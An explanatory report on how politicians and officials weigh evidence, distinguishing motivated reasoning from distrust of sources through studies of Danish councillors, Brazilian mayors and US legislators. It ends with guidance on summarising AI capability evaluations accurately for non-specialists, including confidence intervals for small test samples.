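James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019, writing about research on climate opinion, that people's tendency to rate agreeable evidence more highly does not by itself prove motivated reasoning. Someone who wants only the truth may reject a report because they think climate scientists are unreliable, and will then behave much like someone who rejects it because they dislike what it would mean for petrol prices.

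Officials can distrust a source because its conclusion seems implausible, even if they don't dislike the conclusion, just as anyone would distrust a bathroom scale that showed 300 kilograms. Suppose that half of all testing groups are careful and get the right answer 95% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time. A group of unknown quality reports that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. One official had thought this 80% likely and another 10% likely. Even if neither wants a particular answer, by Bayes' rule the first should now think there is a 61% chance that the group is careful, and the second only a 22% chance.

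Yet both officials should also become more worried, the first moving from 80% to 91% and the second from 10% to 23%. Much the same happened in the death penalty experiments, where people held opposite opinions of the evidence but moved in the same direction, a pattern that perfectly unbiased people could have produced.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that two standard experimental designs often cannot distinguish dislike of a conclusion from distrust of its source. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same study methods to everyone, but tell some people that the study reached a conclusion they like and others that it reached one they dislike. In "party cues", researchers give everyone the same information, but tell some people that a party they favor endorses it and others that a party they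 oppose does.

Both designs assume that the switch affects people's reasoning only through their political motivation. But people may also find a different conclusion more or less plausible given what they already believed, or trust a different party more or less to get the facts right. Either could explain the result without any motivated reasoning.

Taber and Lodge accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that a reader could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article, and that it makes sense to ignore evidence one has reason to doubt. The preference for arguments from friendly organisations among the students in their study is especially hard to interpret, because people who simply trusted those organisations more would have made the same choices.

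### How defenders of motivated reasoning can reply

Defenders can answer that the distrust may itself come from dislike. People may decide a source is unreliable because they dislike what it keeps finding, and then give its unreliability as their reason for rejecting the findings. Some of Taber and Lodge's students, for instance, wrote only that they liked or disliked an argument or its conclusion, although they had been told to put their feelings aside. The bias was also strongest among the students who knew most about politics, who should have been best able to recognise a good argument from the other side. This is weaker evidence, because well-informed people may also have better grounds for their opinions.

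Taber and Lodge's best argument is that people have to judge new evidence at least partly independently of what they already think. Someone who distorts every report until it supports their opinion can never discover that the opinion is wrong, but enough good evidence will eventually change a fair-minded doubter's mind. A briefer can therefore ask a doubtful official in advance what result would convince them and who it would have to come from. If such a result arrives and the official raises a new objection, dislike of the conclusion becomes a more likely explanation than distrust of the source, unless the objection is a good one.

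### An experiment that separates the two

Researchers can separate distrust from dislike by varying the source and the conclusion's appeal independently. Suppose they recruit 400 legislative aides and ask each how likely it is that a certain model could help a novice make a pathogen. All the aides then read the same report, which finds that it could. Half see the name of a testing group they rated trustworthy in an earlier survey, and half see one they rated careless. Separately, half learn that the finding would delay a data centre in their employer's district, and half that it would bring a new testing laboratory there. This makes four groups of 100.

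The finding is the same in all four groups, so it is equally plausible in each, which avoids the problem with outcome switching. The source's interest also stays the same. If the researchers had changed the finding from danger to safety, a developer's report would have gone from hurting the developer's interests to serving them, and even a fair-minded aide would have treated it differently. The researchers should also ask the aides for a probability rather than a decision, because an aide whose district would lose from a rule could reasonably want stronger evidence before supporting it.

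The table gives invented figures for how far each group's estimate would move towards the report, in percentage points, under three explanations.

| Report | Distrust of the source | Dislike of the conclusion | Distrust as a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source, welcome conclusion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Trusted source, unwelcome conclusion | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Distrusted source, welcome conclusion | 5 | 20 | 20 |
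| Distrusted source, unwelcome conclusion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Aides who only distrust the source discount the careless group's report whatever it would mean for their district, while those who only dislike the conclusion discount the finding no matter which group reports it. In the last column, aides overlook a group's carelessness when its finding suits them and remember it when the finding does not. People who favor the motivated reasoning explanation suspect that this is what happens. Real results would probably be a mixture of these patterns.

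The bottom row, where an official hears an unwelcome conclusion from a distrusted source, is the same in every column. Briefers meet resistance most often in this situation, and nobody can tell from that reaction alone which explanation is right.

A briefer who deals with a single official cannot run an experiment, but can look at how the official reacts when only the source or only the conclusion changes. If the official accepts the same finding from a group they respect, the problem was probably distrust of the original source. If the official has happily quoted the distrusted group when its results were convenient, the problem is more likely to be dislike of the conclusion.

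### What to do about each

If an official distrusts the source, a more trusted one should help, as should test logs that the official can have someone check. These may not help much if the problem is dislike, because an official who dislikes the conclusion has the same reason to look for faults in the new source or the logs. It may work better to address whatever makes the conclusion unwelcome, though the briefer should not soften the warning itself. For example, the minister with the data centre may find a warning about biological misuse easier to accept after learning that the proposed remedy, a safety test before release, would not delay construction.

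Officials may also rely less on a source's name when they know more about the evidence itself. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments on when people follow a political party's position. Information about the policy weakened the party's influence, but thinking harder did not. By analogy, including the actual result in a summary should reduce the influence of the author's name, while asking readers to think carefully probably won't.

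Mistaking an official's distrust of the source for dislike of the conclusion is probably worse than the reverse. A briefer who decides that an official is biased will stop taking the official's objections seriously, and some of them may be correct. The reverse mistake mostly wastes time, as the briefer looks for one respected messenger after another.

### Public and expert opinion on AI

Motivated reasoning should be strongest on issues where people already have firm political loyalties, and AI was not yet such an issue in late 2024. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey experiment conducted that October and November with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would create jobs and raise productivity. Others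 read that the technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and a third group read a balanced statement. The remaining 3,304 read no statement.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People's views changed most when a statement contradicted their earlier opinion. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents, or between the three countries.

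Participants could also choose to support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less likely to say they would sign any petition, and those still willing to sign shifted towards the balanced one. The pessimistic statement had increased demand for intervention, but it had no significant effect on signing.

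Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why parties have not fought over AI. A party wins few supporters by taking a strong position when the public is moderate and nobody knows who will gain or lose from the technology. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested voters, not parties. Some groups also became more polarised after reading a statement, including people over 65 and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

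These results are encouraging for anyone who has to present unwelcome evidence about AI, but they don't settle whether the public would resist evidence about dangerous capabilities. The statements were about jobs and came from an unspecified politician, so we can't tell how much trust in the source would have mattered. The effects on policy opinions had disappeared in a follow-up survey of 2,991 people about two months later, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. AI is also a far more prominent political issue now than in 2024.

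Experts have firmer opinions about AI, so one might expect them to be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and about 10% responded. The 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

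Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear effect of any text. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their beliefs and find them hard to change. But only 87 people got past the reading task, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. If individual changes varied by about one point on the five-point scale, a text would have to move people roughly 0.8 points more than the WIRED article for the survey to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The experts may also have already known the arguments, in which case even an open-minded reader would have had no reason to change their view.

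Lack of knowledge could be a third source of resistance, besides distrust and dislike. Only 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, which its tables contradict.) Experts who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks.

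In written comments, one reader complained that a text offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that it extrapolated naively from a graph. An unbiased expert could make these criticisms of the reasoning, but so could one who disliked the conclusion and was looking for a fault. Russell's text got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing. Since the author, the argument and the style all differed between texts, we can't tell from the ratings whether readers trusted Russell more or found his argument better. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey and giving some readers his text under another name.

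## How politicians and officials respond to evidence in experiments

Most participants in the experiments on motivated reasoning were students or ordinary voters. Politicians and officials could handle evidence better, because reading reports is part of their job, or worse, because they have promises to keep and a party to defend. Researchers have tested them in Denmark, Brazil and the United States, and at two international development banks. The results seem to conflict. Danish councillors misread simple figures that went against their politics, while Brazilian mayors changed their beliefs, and sometimes their policies, after hearing about research.

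### Danish councillors and unwelcome figures

In November 2014 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take an online survey, and 954 did. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and care for elderly people, and councillors often disagree about whether the municipality or private companies should provide such services. The survey first measured each councillor's position on this.

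Each councillor then saw a table showing the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users for two schools or two road maintenance suppliers, and had to choose the better performer. The councillors were told that the data were fictitious. To answer, they had to work out percentages. For example, if one school has 168 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and another has 375 and 125, the second has more than twice as many satisfied parents, but only 75% of its parents are satisfied, compared with 84% at the first. The survey tables used the same two percentages.

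Some councillors saw figures labelled "School A" and "School B", and others saw the same figures labelled "public school" and "private school". With the neutral labels, 73–77% chose correctly (guessing would have given 50%), and their politics made no significant difference. With the political labels, an estimated 84–98% of those whose views fitted the result best chose correctly, compared with 38–61% of those whose views fitted it worst.

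The bias was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth, about roads, was in the same direction. Baekgaard and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,006 members of the public in 2016. These respondents showed bias about schools but no detectable bias about roads, and overall they did not differ significantly from the councillors. Experience in office didn't seem to make councillors less prone to the error.

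Councillors who chose wrongly may have found the result implausible rather than unwelcome, for instance because they had seen many good public schools. Baekgaard and colleagues think this unlikely, because they had told councillors to judge only by the figures in front of them. Their third experiment also provides evidence against this explanation.

In the third experiment, all the councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries. They saw one, three or five sets of results, each for a different type of injury. In every set, the same provider succeeded with about 83% of patients and the other with about 75%.

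More sets of results should have helped even a stubborn councillor. A councillor might be 90% sure that the public provider is better, and give each set of results favouring the private provider a likelihood ratio of 3. One set would raise the probability that the private provider is better from 10% to only 25%, so the councillor could reasonably still choose the public one. Five independent sets would raise that probability to 96%.

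The extra evidence mainly helped councillors who already liked the conclusion. When the private provider had done better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of evidence to 50 with five. The estimated share of correct answers rose from 77% to 92% among councillors who welcomed the result and changed little among those who did not.

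Extra sets of evidence had no statistically significant effect on how well councillors read unwelcome results. The gap between their reading of welcome and unwelcome results widened significantly only when they saw five sets that favoured the private provider, and the public showed no such pattern. Two members of the team described the work for general readers in Good Authority under the heading "More evidence can hurt instead of helping", which overstates these findings.

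Baekgaard and colleagues could not establish why. Five sets of figures take more arithmetic than one, so some councillors may have felt overloaded and fallen back on what they already believed. Others may have thought harder, but mainly about how to defend their position. Some may have read the table correctly and still chosen their preferred provider to express their politics. A wrong answer about an invented clinic has no consequences, so error rates could be lower when a real decision depends on the figures.

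### Having to defend an answer

People often think more carefully when they have to explain themselves, so Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested whether making politicians justify their judgements would help. They showed 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public a similar table about two suppliers of elder care, with satisfaction rates of 83.0% and 74.7%. Some participants also had to write up to three lines to persuade a person who thought the other supplier was better.

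The table gives the estimated share of correct answers among people whose views fitted the result worst and best.

| Group | Had to justify the answer? | Correct when the result was least welcome | Correct when it was most welcome | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | No | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 |

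Having to justify their answers made councillors more biased and the public less biased, though the effect on the public was only marginally significant. The effect on councillors and the difference between the two groups were both statistically significant.

In a separate experiment with 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public, Christensen and Moynihan hid figures about two schools behind ten boxes on a screen and recorded how long people kept the boxes open. Councillors who had to justify their answer spent 29.3 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24.3 seconds for other councillors. Members of the public also read for about 15% longer when they had to justify their answer. Lack of effort therefore does not explain the councillors' problem, but the two groups may have been looking for different things.

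Christensen and Moynihan attribute this to politicians learning on the job to defend a position. Voters and colleagues punish politicians who seem inconsistent, whereas members of the public can change their minds without being punished. In line with this explanation, the requirement increased bias among councillors who had served for at least five years and had no effect on those elected the year before. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't.

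The requirement helped members of the public with a strong interest in politics the most. This counts against the alternative, that politics attracts people who are already stubborn, because these members of the public should then have reacted like councillors. These comparisons were exploratory, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

For their experiments on justification, Christensen and Moynihan collected their main data from the same 2,445 Danish councillors, in the same weeks, as Baekgaard and colleagues. Many of the same people probably took part in both studies, so the two shouldn't be counted as fully separate evidence of bias among Danish politicians.

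If legislators react as the councillors did, a public hearing may be a poor place to introduce unwelcome evidence about AI, because they must state and defend a view in front of opponents, often within minutes of learning of the evidence. A private briefing before they have taken a position might work better, although neither Danish team compared the two.

### Good news and variance neglect

The Danish researchers measured only whether politicians could read a result. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far results changed people's beliefs. They questioned 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, most of them at the banks' workshops or headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning officials in government agencies and ministries rather than elected politicians. The rest were split almost equally between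 researchers and practitioners, such as the banks' operational staff.

Participants estimated how many percentage points two imaginary programmes, one paying families and one providing school meals, would each add to a school enrolment rate of 90%. They also assigned probabilities to the possible answers to show how sure they were. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of their estimates, even though they knew less about such programmes.

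Participants then saw results from two further studies. The experiment randomly varied whether one of these results was two points better or two points worse than the participant's own estimate, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, so a wide one means that the study leaves much uncertain.

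Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. For an estimate of this kind, the rule takes a simple form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Variance is a measure of uncertainty, the square of the standard deviation. The value of k ranges from 0, where the person ignores the study, to 1, where they adopt its result. Suppose an official expects a programme to add 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is one half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's standard deviation is 2, k is one fifth and the new estimate should be 3.4. An official who answers 3.7 in both cases has ignored the difference in precision. Giving too little weight to an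 estimate's uncertainty is called *variance neglect*.

Vivalt and Coville found noisy signs of variance neglect. When they compared people who saw narrow intervals with people who saw wide ones, the effect was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Their estimates of the typical person's bias pointed more clearly to neglect in all the professional groups.

Vivalt and Coville also found that people gave more weight to good news. In the version that allowed for noise in people's answers, k was about 0.17 higher when results were better than expected than when they were worse. When they kept only answers with k between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 or less and was no longer significant. Only 55% of the answers were in that range, so many participants were either using another method or struggling with the task.

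In a simulation with six new studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics, the two biases led a person to expect an effect of 4.5 points when an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1, an overestimate of about 9%. The person was also too sure, with a 95% range that was 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying heavily on these figures, which depend on the starting beliefs and on what the studies find.

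Officials do take some account of uncertainty. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for the cash payments gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave research 5.7 points more.

Part of the problem may be that people do not understand confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers, who were not officials, how many tokens they would pay to see studies of different precision before making a forecast. An ideal reasoner would have paid an average of 39.8 tokens for the most precise study and 4.9 for the least precise. The workers offered 22.4 and 17.4. They also offered more for the same study when it came with a 99% interval instead of a 95% interval. They did somewhat better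 when they saw sample sizes, which matters for anyone writing up a test.

### Whether "good news" includes reports of danger

In Vivalt and Coville's survey, a higher number always meant that a programme had helped more children. The participants design, fund or study such programmes, so most of them presumably hoped for high numbers. In a test of whether an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen, a higher number is bad news, so the finding could carry over to such tests in two opposite ways.

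If people give extra weight to whatever they hope is true, most officials will underreact to reports of danger and overreact to reassuring ones. But if they give extra weight to results that are larger than they expected, they will overreact to reports of danger. Suppose an official expects 20% of novices to succeed with a model's help, a test finds 30%, and the official gives the old belief and the test equal weight. The new estimate should be 25%. An official who resists bad news might treat the 30% as 28% and end at 24%, while one impressed by large numbers might treat it as 32% and end at 26%.

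Vivalt and Coville's data cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher could test them by repeating the survey with an outcome where higher is worse, such as the share of children who drop out of school. Officials also differ in what they consider good news. A minister who has promised a data centre will hope that a model is safe, but a legislator who has campaigned for strict rules on AI may find evidence of danger convenient. Until someone repeats the survey in this way, it would be wrong to cite this research as proof that officials play down AI risk.

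The finding on variance neglect is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. If 3 of 10 novices complete a dangerous task, the success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If 300 of 1,000 complete it, the interval is only about 27% to 33%. An official who treats the two tests alike will be too alarmed when a small test finds danger and too reassured when it finds none.

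### Brazilian mayors who changed their minds

The most encouraging results come from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study conducted in Brazil with the National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds large conferences for local leaders. Brazilian mayors control much of their municipality's policy, so changing one mayor's mind can change policy for a whole town.

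In the first of two experiments, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve the children's cognitive skills. Each official then had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to see the result of a real study.

Participants offered an average of 45 tickets, worth about $36, for the result, and 99% offered something. Hjort and colleagues gave most participants the result for free regardless of their offer, so the findings about belief do not come only from those most eager to see it.

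On average, the officials gave about one third of the weight to the study and two thirds to their earlier beliefs when they revised their estimates. A mayor who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a study finding 0.1 would typically move to about 0.3. The pattern also held for disappointing results. The average estimate fell by 0.07 among officials who saw a large American study and rose by 0.10 among those who saw a small Jamaican one.

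Individual officials varied widely around these averages. About 28% did not change their estimate at all, and 15% moved away from the study's result. The survey's design explains some of this, since officials could only answer in steps of 0.1. Someone who moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would have reported 0.5 both times. But some officials probably ignored a result they had been willing to pay for.

Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that fitted their existing opinion. Officials also gave good and bad news almost equal weight. The weight on good news was 0.02 higher, with a margin of error of about 0.13. A small preference for good news is still possible, so the result doesn't clearly contradict Vivalt and Coville's.

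The officials did show something close to variance neglect. They gave more weight to larger studies, but far less than the difference in size warranted. A Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If precision depended only on size, the ratio of the weight officials gave the study to the weight they gave their old belief should also have been about 11 times as large for the Colombian study. It was 1.8 times as large. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

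The second experiment tested whether research changes policy among 1,818 mayors who attended a conference in late 2016. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained the findings of several trials, including one in Peru where simple letters raised compliance by 10%. About 38% of the invited mayors came, although they could have spent the time meeting other politicians.

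Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% used reminders. Attending raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points. To estimate this, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference because some invited mayors didn't attend. Directly comparing mayors who attended with those who didn't would have been misleading, because those who attended may have been keener on collecting taxes anyway.

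The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Inviting mayors raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points, since most of those invited didn't attend. Still, few experiments have tested whether evidence changes a government's decisions, and this one found an effect more than a year later. Both the mayors and their tax officials also estimated the letters' effectiveness more accurately by then, so the information seems to have spread within the town halls.

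The session may have worked for reasons other than the evidence it presented. Some mayors may have heard of reminder letters for the first time, or followed what sounded like advice from a respected organisation. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without research might have had the same effect. It is less likely that the session made mayors keener to collect taxes in general, because it did not increase the use of financial incentives for taxpayers.

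The letters were also an easy policy to adopt. They cost little, offend few people and bring in money for the mayor to spend. A rule that delays the release of an AI model has visible costs and powerful opponents, and if it works, the public may never notice the harm it prevented. A similar session about AI risk could therefore have a much smaller effect.

### US legislators and officials on AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested what makes politicians pay attention to AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, inviting them to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background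 on the think tank and a link to its website.

Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 legislators had engaged with the control email, about 134 would have engaged with a story and about 128 with expert information.

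Messages about ethical and social effects did as well as messages about the economy and competition with China. This was true regardless of party, according to Schiff and Schiff's account for the London School of Economics. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not passed a law on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. That leaves a gap in states with neither experience nor resources.

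A click shows that someone noticed the message, but not that they understood or believed it. An aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. The email experiment also did not test whether a story gives people an accurate idea of a risk. Like other reports of single incidents, the account of Williams's arrest gives no failure rate, so it could leave a legislator too worried or not worried enough. Stories and expert information may attract equal attention but affect beliefs very differently.

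How officials respond to evidence about AI also depends on what they already think. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials' views on AI in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. By 2023, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%.

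Democratic and Republican officials disagreed more about rules for AI than about its risks. Across the two surveys, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected it to increase misinformation, and the parties had similar views on most such effects. But Democrats supported most of the proposed policies more than Republicans did. This suggests that Republicans who opposed a rule on AI at the time often did not dispute that AI carried risks, so more evidence of risk might not have changed their position.

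Many officials had no firm view on the largest dangers. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers. People with weak opinions should change their view more in response to good evidence than people with strong ones, but variance neglect may also lead them to change it too much in response to a poor test.

### When officials learn from evidence

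The Danish and Brazilian results conflict partly because the researchers measured learning differently. The Danish councillors had to choose one of two providers, while the Brazilian officials gave a number. A councillor whose confidence that the public provider was better fell from 90% to 60% would still have chosen it, and Baekgaard and colleagues would have counted the answer as wrong. A Brazilian mayor whose estimate moved part of the way toward the evidence would have counted as having learned. The Danish councillors may therefore have learned more than their error rates suggest.

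Politics probably explains much of the rest. Danish councillors read the figures well when the labels were neutral, but badly when the labels stood for the two sides of an old argument. A Brazilian mayor who learned that a children's programme worked less well than expected did not have to concede anything to an opponent. Political disagreement varies in degree, though. Road maintenance is less contentious in Denmark than schools, but councillors' views still affected how they read some of the figures. In Brazil, left-leaning mayors gave somewhat more weight to studies of the children's programme.

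Officials' responses also depend on what they would have to do if the evidence were true. The reminder letters gave mayors a cheap way to get something they already wanted, whereas a councillor who accepted that a private school was better might have had to abandon a position voters knew about. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied the politics and the cost of a policy separately while keeping the evidence the same.

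In the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer argues that lawmakers take cues from colleagues who know a subject. He describes briefing about 75 members of a southern US state legislature, each on four bills he picked at random from 16. If he is right, a briefer does not need to reach every lawmaker, and a sceptic who ignores the evidence itself may later follow a well-informed ally.

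Opposition can also weaken with time. In Good Authority, the two Danish researchers point out that few politicians can stay credible if they deny clear evidence for years. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this among politicians with strong opposing views.

None of these experiments gave officials evidence that an AI system had a dangerous capability, so they apply to AI risk only by analogy. In 2022 and 2023, many US officials were closer to the Brazilian mayors than to the Danish councillors, since they were worried and uncertain and few had a public position on AI to defend. AI has since become an election issue, and more politicians have taken sides. An aide or regulator who has never spoken publicly about AI may still revise an estimate much as the mayors did. A legislator who has campaigned on the subject is more likely to treat a new test result as the experienced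 councillors treated the satisfaction figures, citing it if it supports their position and otherwise changing the subject.

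## Writing up a capability evaluation for non-specialists

An official with no firm view of AI may form one from a single paragraph about a test. The full report may be fifty pages long, so whoever condenses it strongly influences what the official believes. A good summary gives a non-specialist enough information to judge how worrying the result is.

### What to include

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a useful example. The institute, a UK government body, published it in April 2026 after testing the Anthropic model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,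 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| What to state | In this test |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Task | A 32-step takeover of a simulated company network |
| Human comparison | An estimated 20 hours for a person |
| Tools and safeguards | Access to the network and an instruction to attack it; no defenders |
| Attempts and successes | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
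| Uncertainty | A true success rate of roughly 11% to 60% |
| Who ran and paid for the test | A government body, which relied on the developer for access |
| What the result does not show | Whether the model could attack a well-defended network |

Writers often leave the human comparison vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, notes that developers may claim a score "above human average" without saying which humans. Beating the average virologist at virology takes far more knowledge than beating the average adult. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate, so a summary should keep the word "estimated".

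The institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have broken in from outside or would have attacked unprompted. The institute's post also doesn't mention whether Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were active, so readers can't tell whether an ordinary customer could get the same result. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, was clearer in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which listed both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions.

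METR also acknowledged that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information. A summary should mention these limits, because "independent evaluation" alone suggests more freedom than METR had.

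Tests can differ from real attacks in ways that make a model look either more or less dangerous, and a writer who mentions only one kind of difference will mislead the reader. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so many real networks would be harder to attack. But the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

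Success in a test also doesn't show how much harm will follow. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. The tests could still be right, since safeguards, good defences or a lack of willing attackers could also explain why no catastrophe followed. But the example is a good reason not to present a test score as a forecast of attacks.

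Researchers have begun to standardise these reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* combines earlier recommendations into a standard that outsiders can use to judge a test, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an "interpretive layer" for evaluation reports. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* interprets results for policymakers directly, using research on more than 30 systems. A standard format makes omissions easier to notice, but a developer could fill in every field and still have run a poor test.

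### Whether six successes are better than three

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. A journalist could correctly write that the measured success rate had doubled in a month, but the model's ability may not have doubled.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed in the long run. The Wilson interval is a confidence interval suited to small samples. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

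centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the centre is 0.572 and the half-width is 0.260, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. (The interval of 7% to 65% given earlier for 3 novices in 10 comes from a more cautious method.) The two intervals overlap, so both versions could have the same true success rate, such as 45%.

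Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so it is better to look at the difference itself. A standard way of combining the two intervals puts the newer version's true success rate between 12 percentage points below the older one's and 60 points above it. If the versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time.

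A likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. True rates of exactly 30% and 60% fit the scores best, but even they make the scores only about 2.5 times as likely as a shared rate of 45% does. An official who thought there was a 50% chance that the newer version was better should therefore raise that to no more than about 72%. If the true rate had risen from 30% to 60%, the institute would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

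The institute had other evidence of improvement. The newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never finished it. The newer version is probably better, but a summary that cites only the 3 and the 6 from the first network doesn't show this.

These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts on one network. Even after 1,000 attempts on The Last Ones, nobody would know how the model would perform on a different network or one with defenders.

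### Three summaries of the same result

A misleading summary of the May result might read, "AI can now take over company networks on its own, and its success rate has doubled in a month." This leaves out that the test was simulated, that the model already had some access, and that there were no defenders. It also presents as a trend a difference that could be due to chance.

An overcautious summary might read: "An AI model did well in an artificial exercise, but the sample was too small to draw any conclusions." The last claim is false, because six complete attacks are enough to show that the model can carry out this kind of attack under these conditions. An official who reads this summary may do nothing about a danger that the institute considers serious enough to advise companies to improve their basic security.

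A sound summary could be: "In a UK government test, a version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, a task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, but the model already had access to the network and faced no defenders." The sentence is long, but every part of it affects how worried the reader should be. A second sentence, if there is room, should give the interval and explain that ten attempts are too few to tell whether the newer version is better than the old one.

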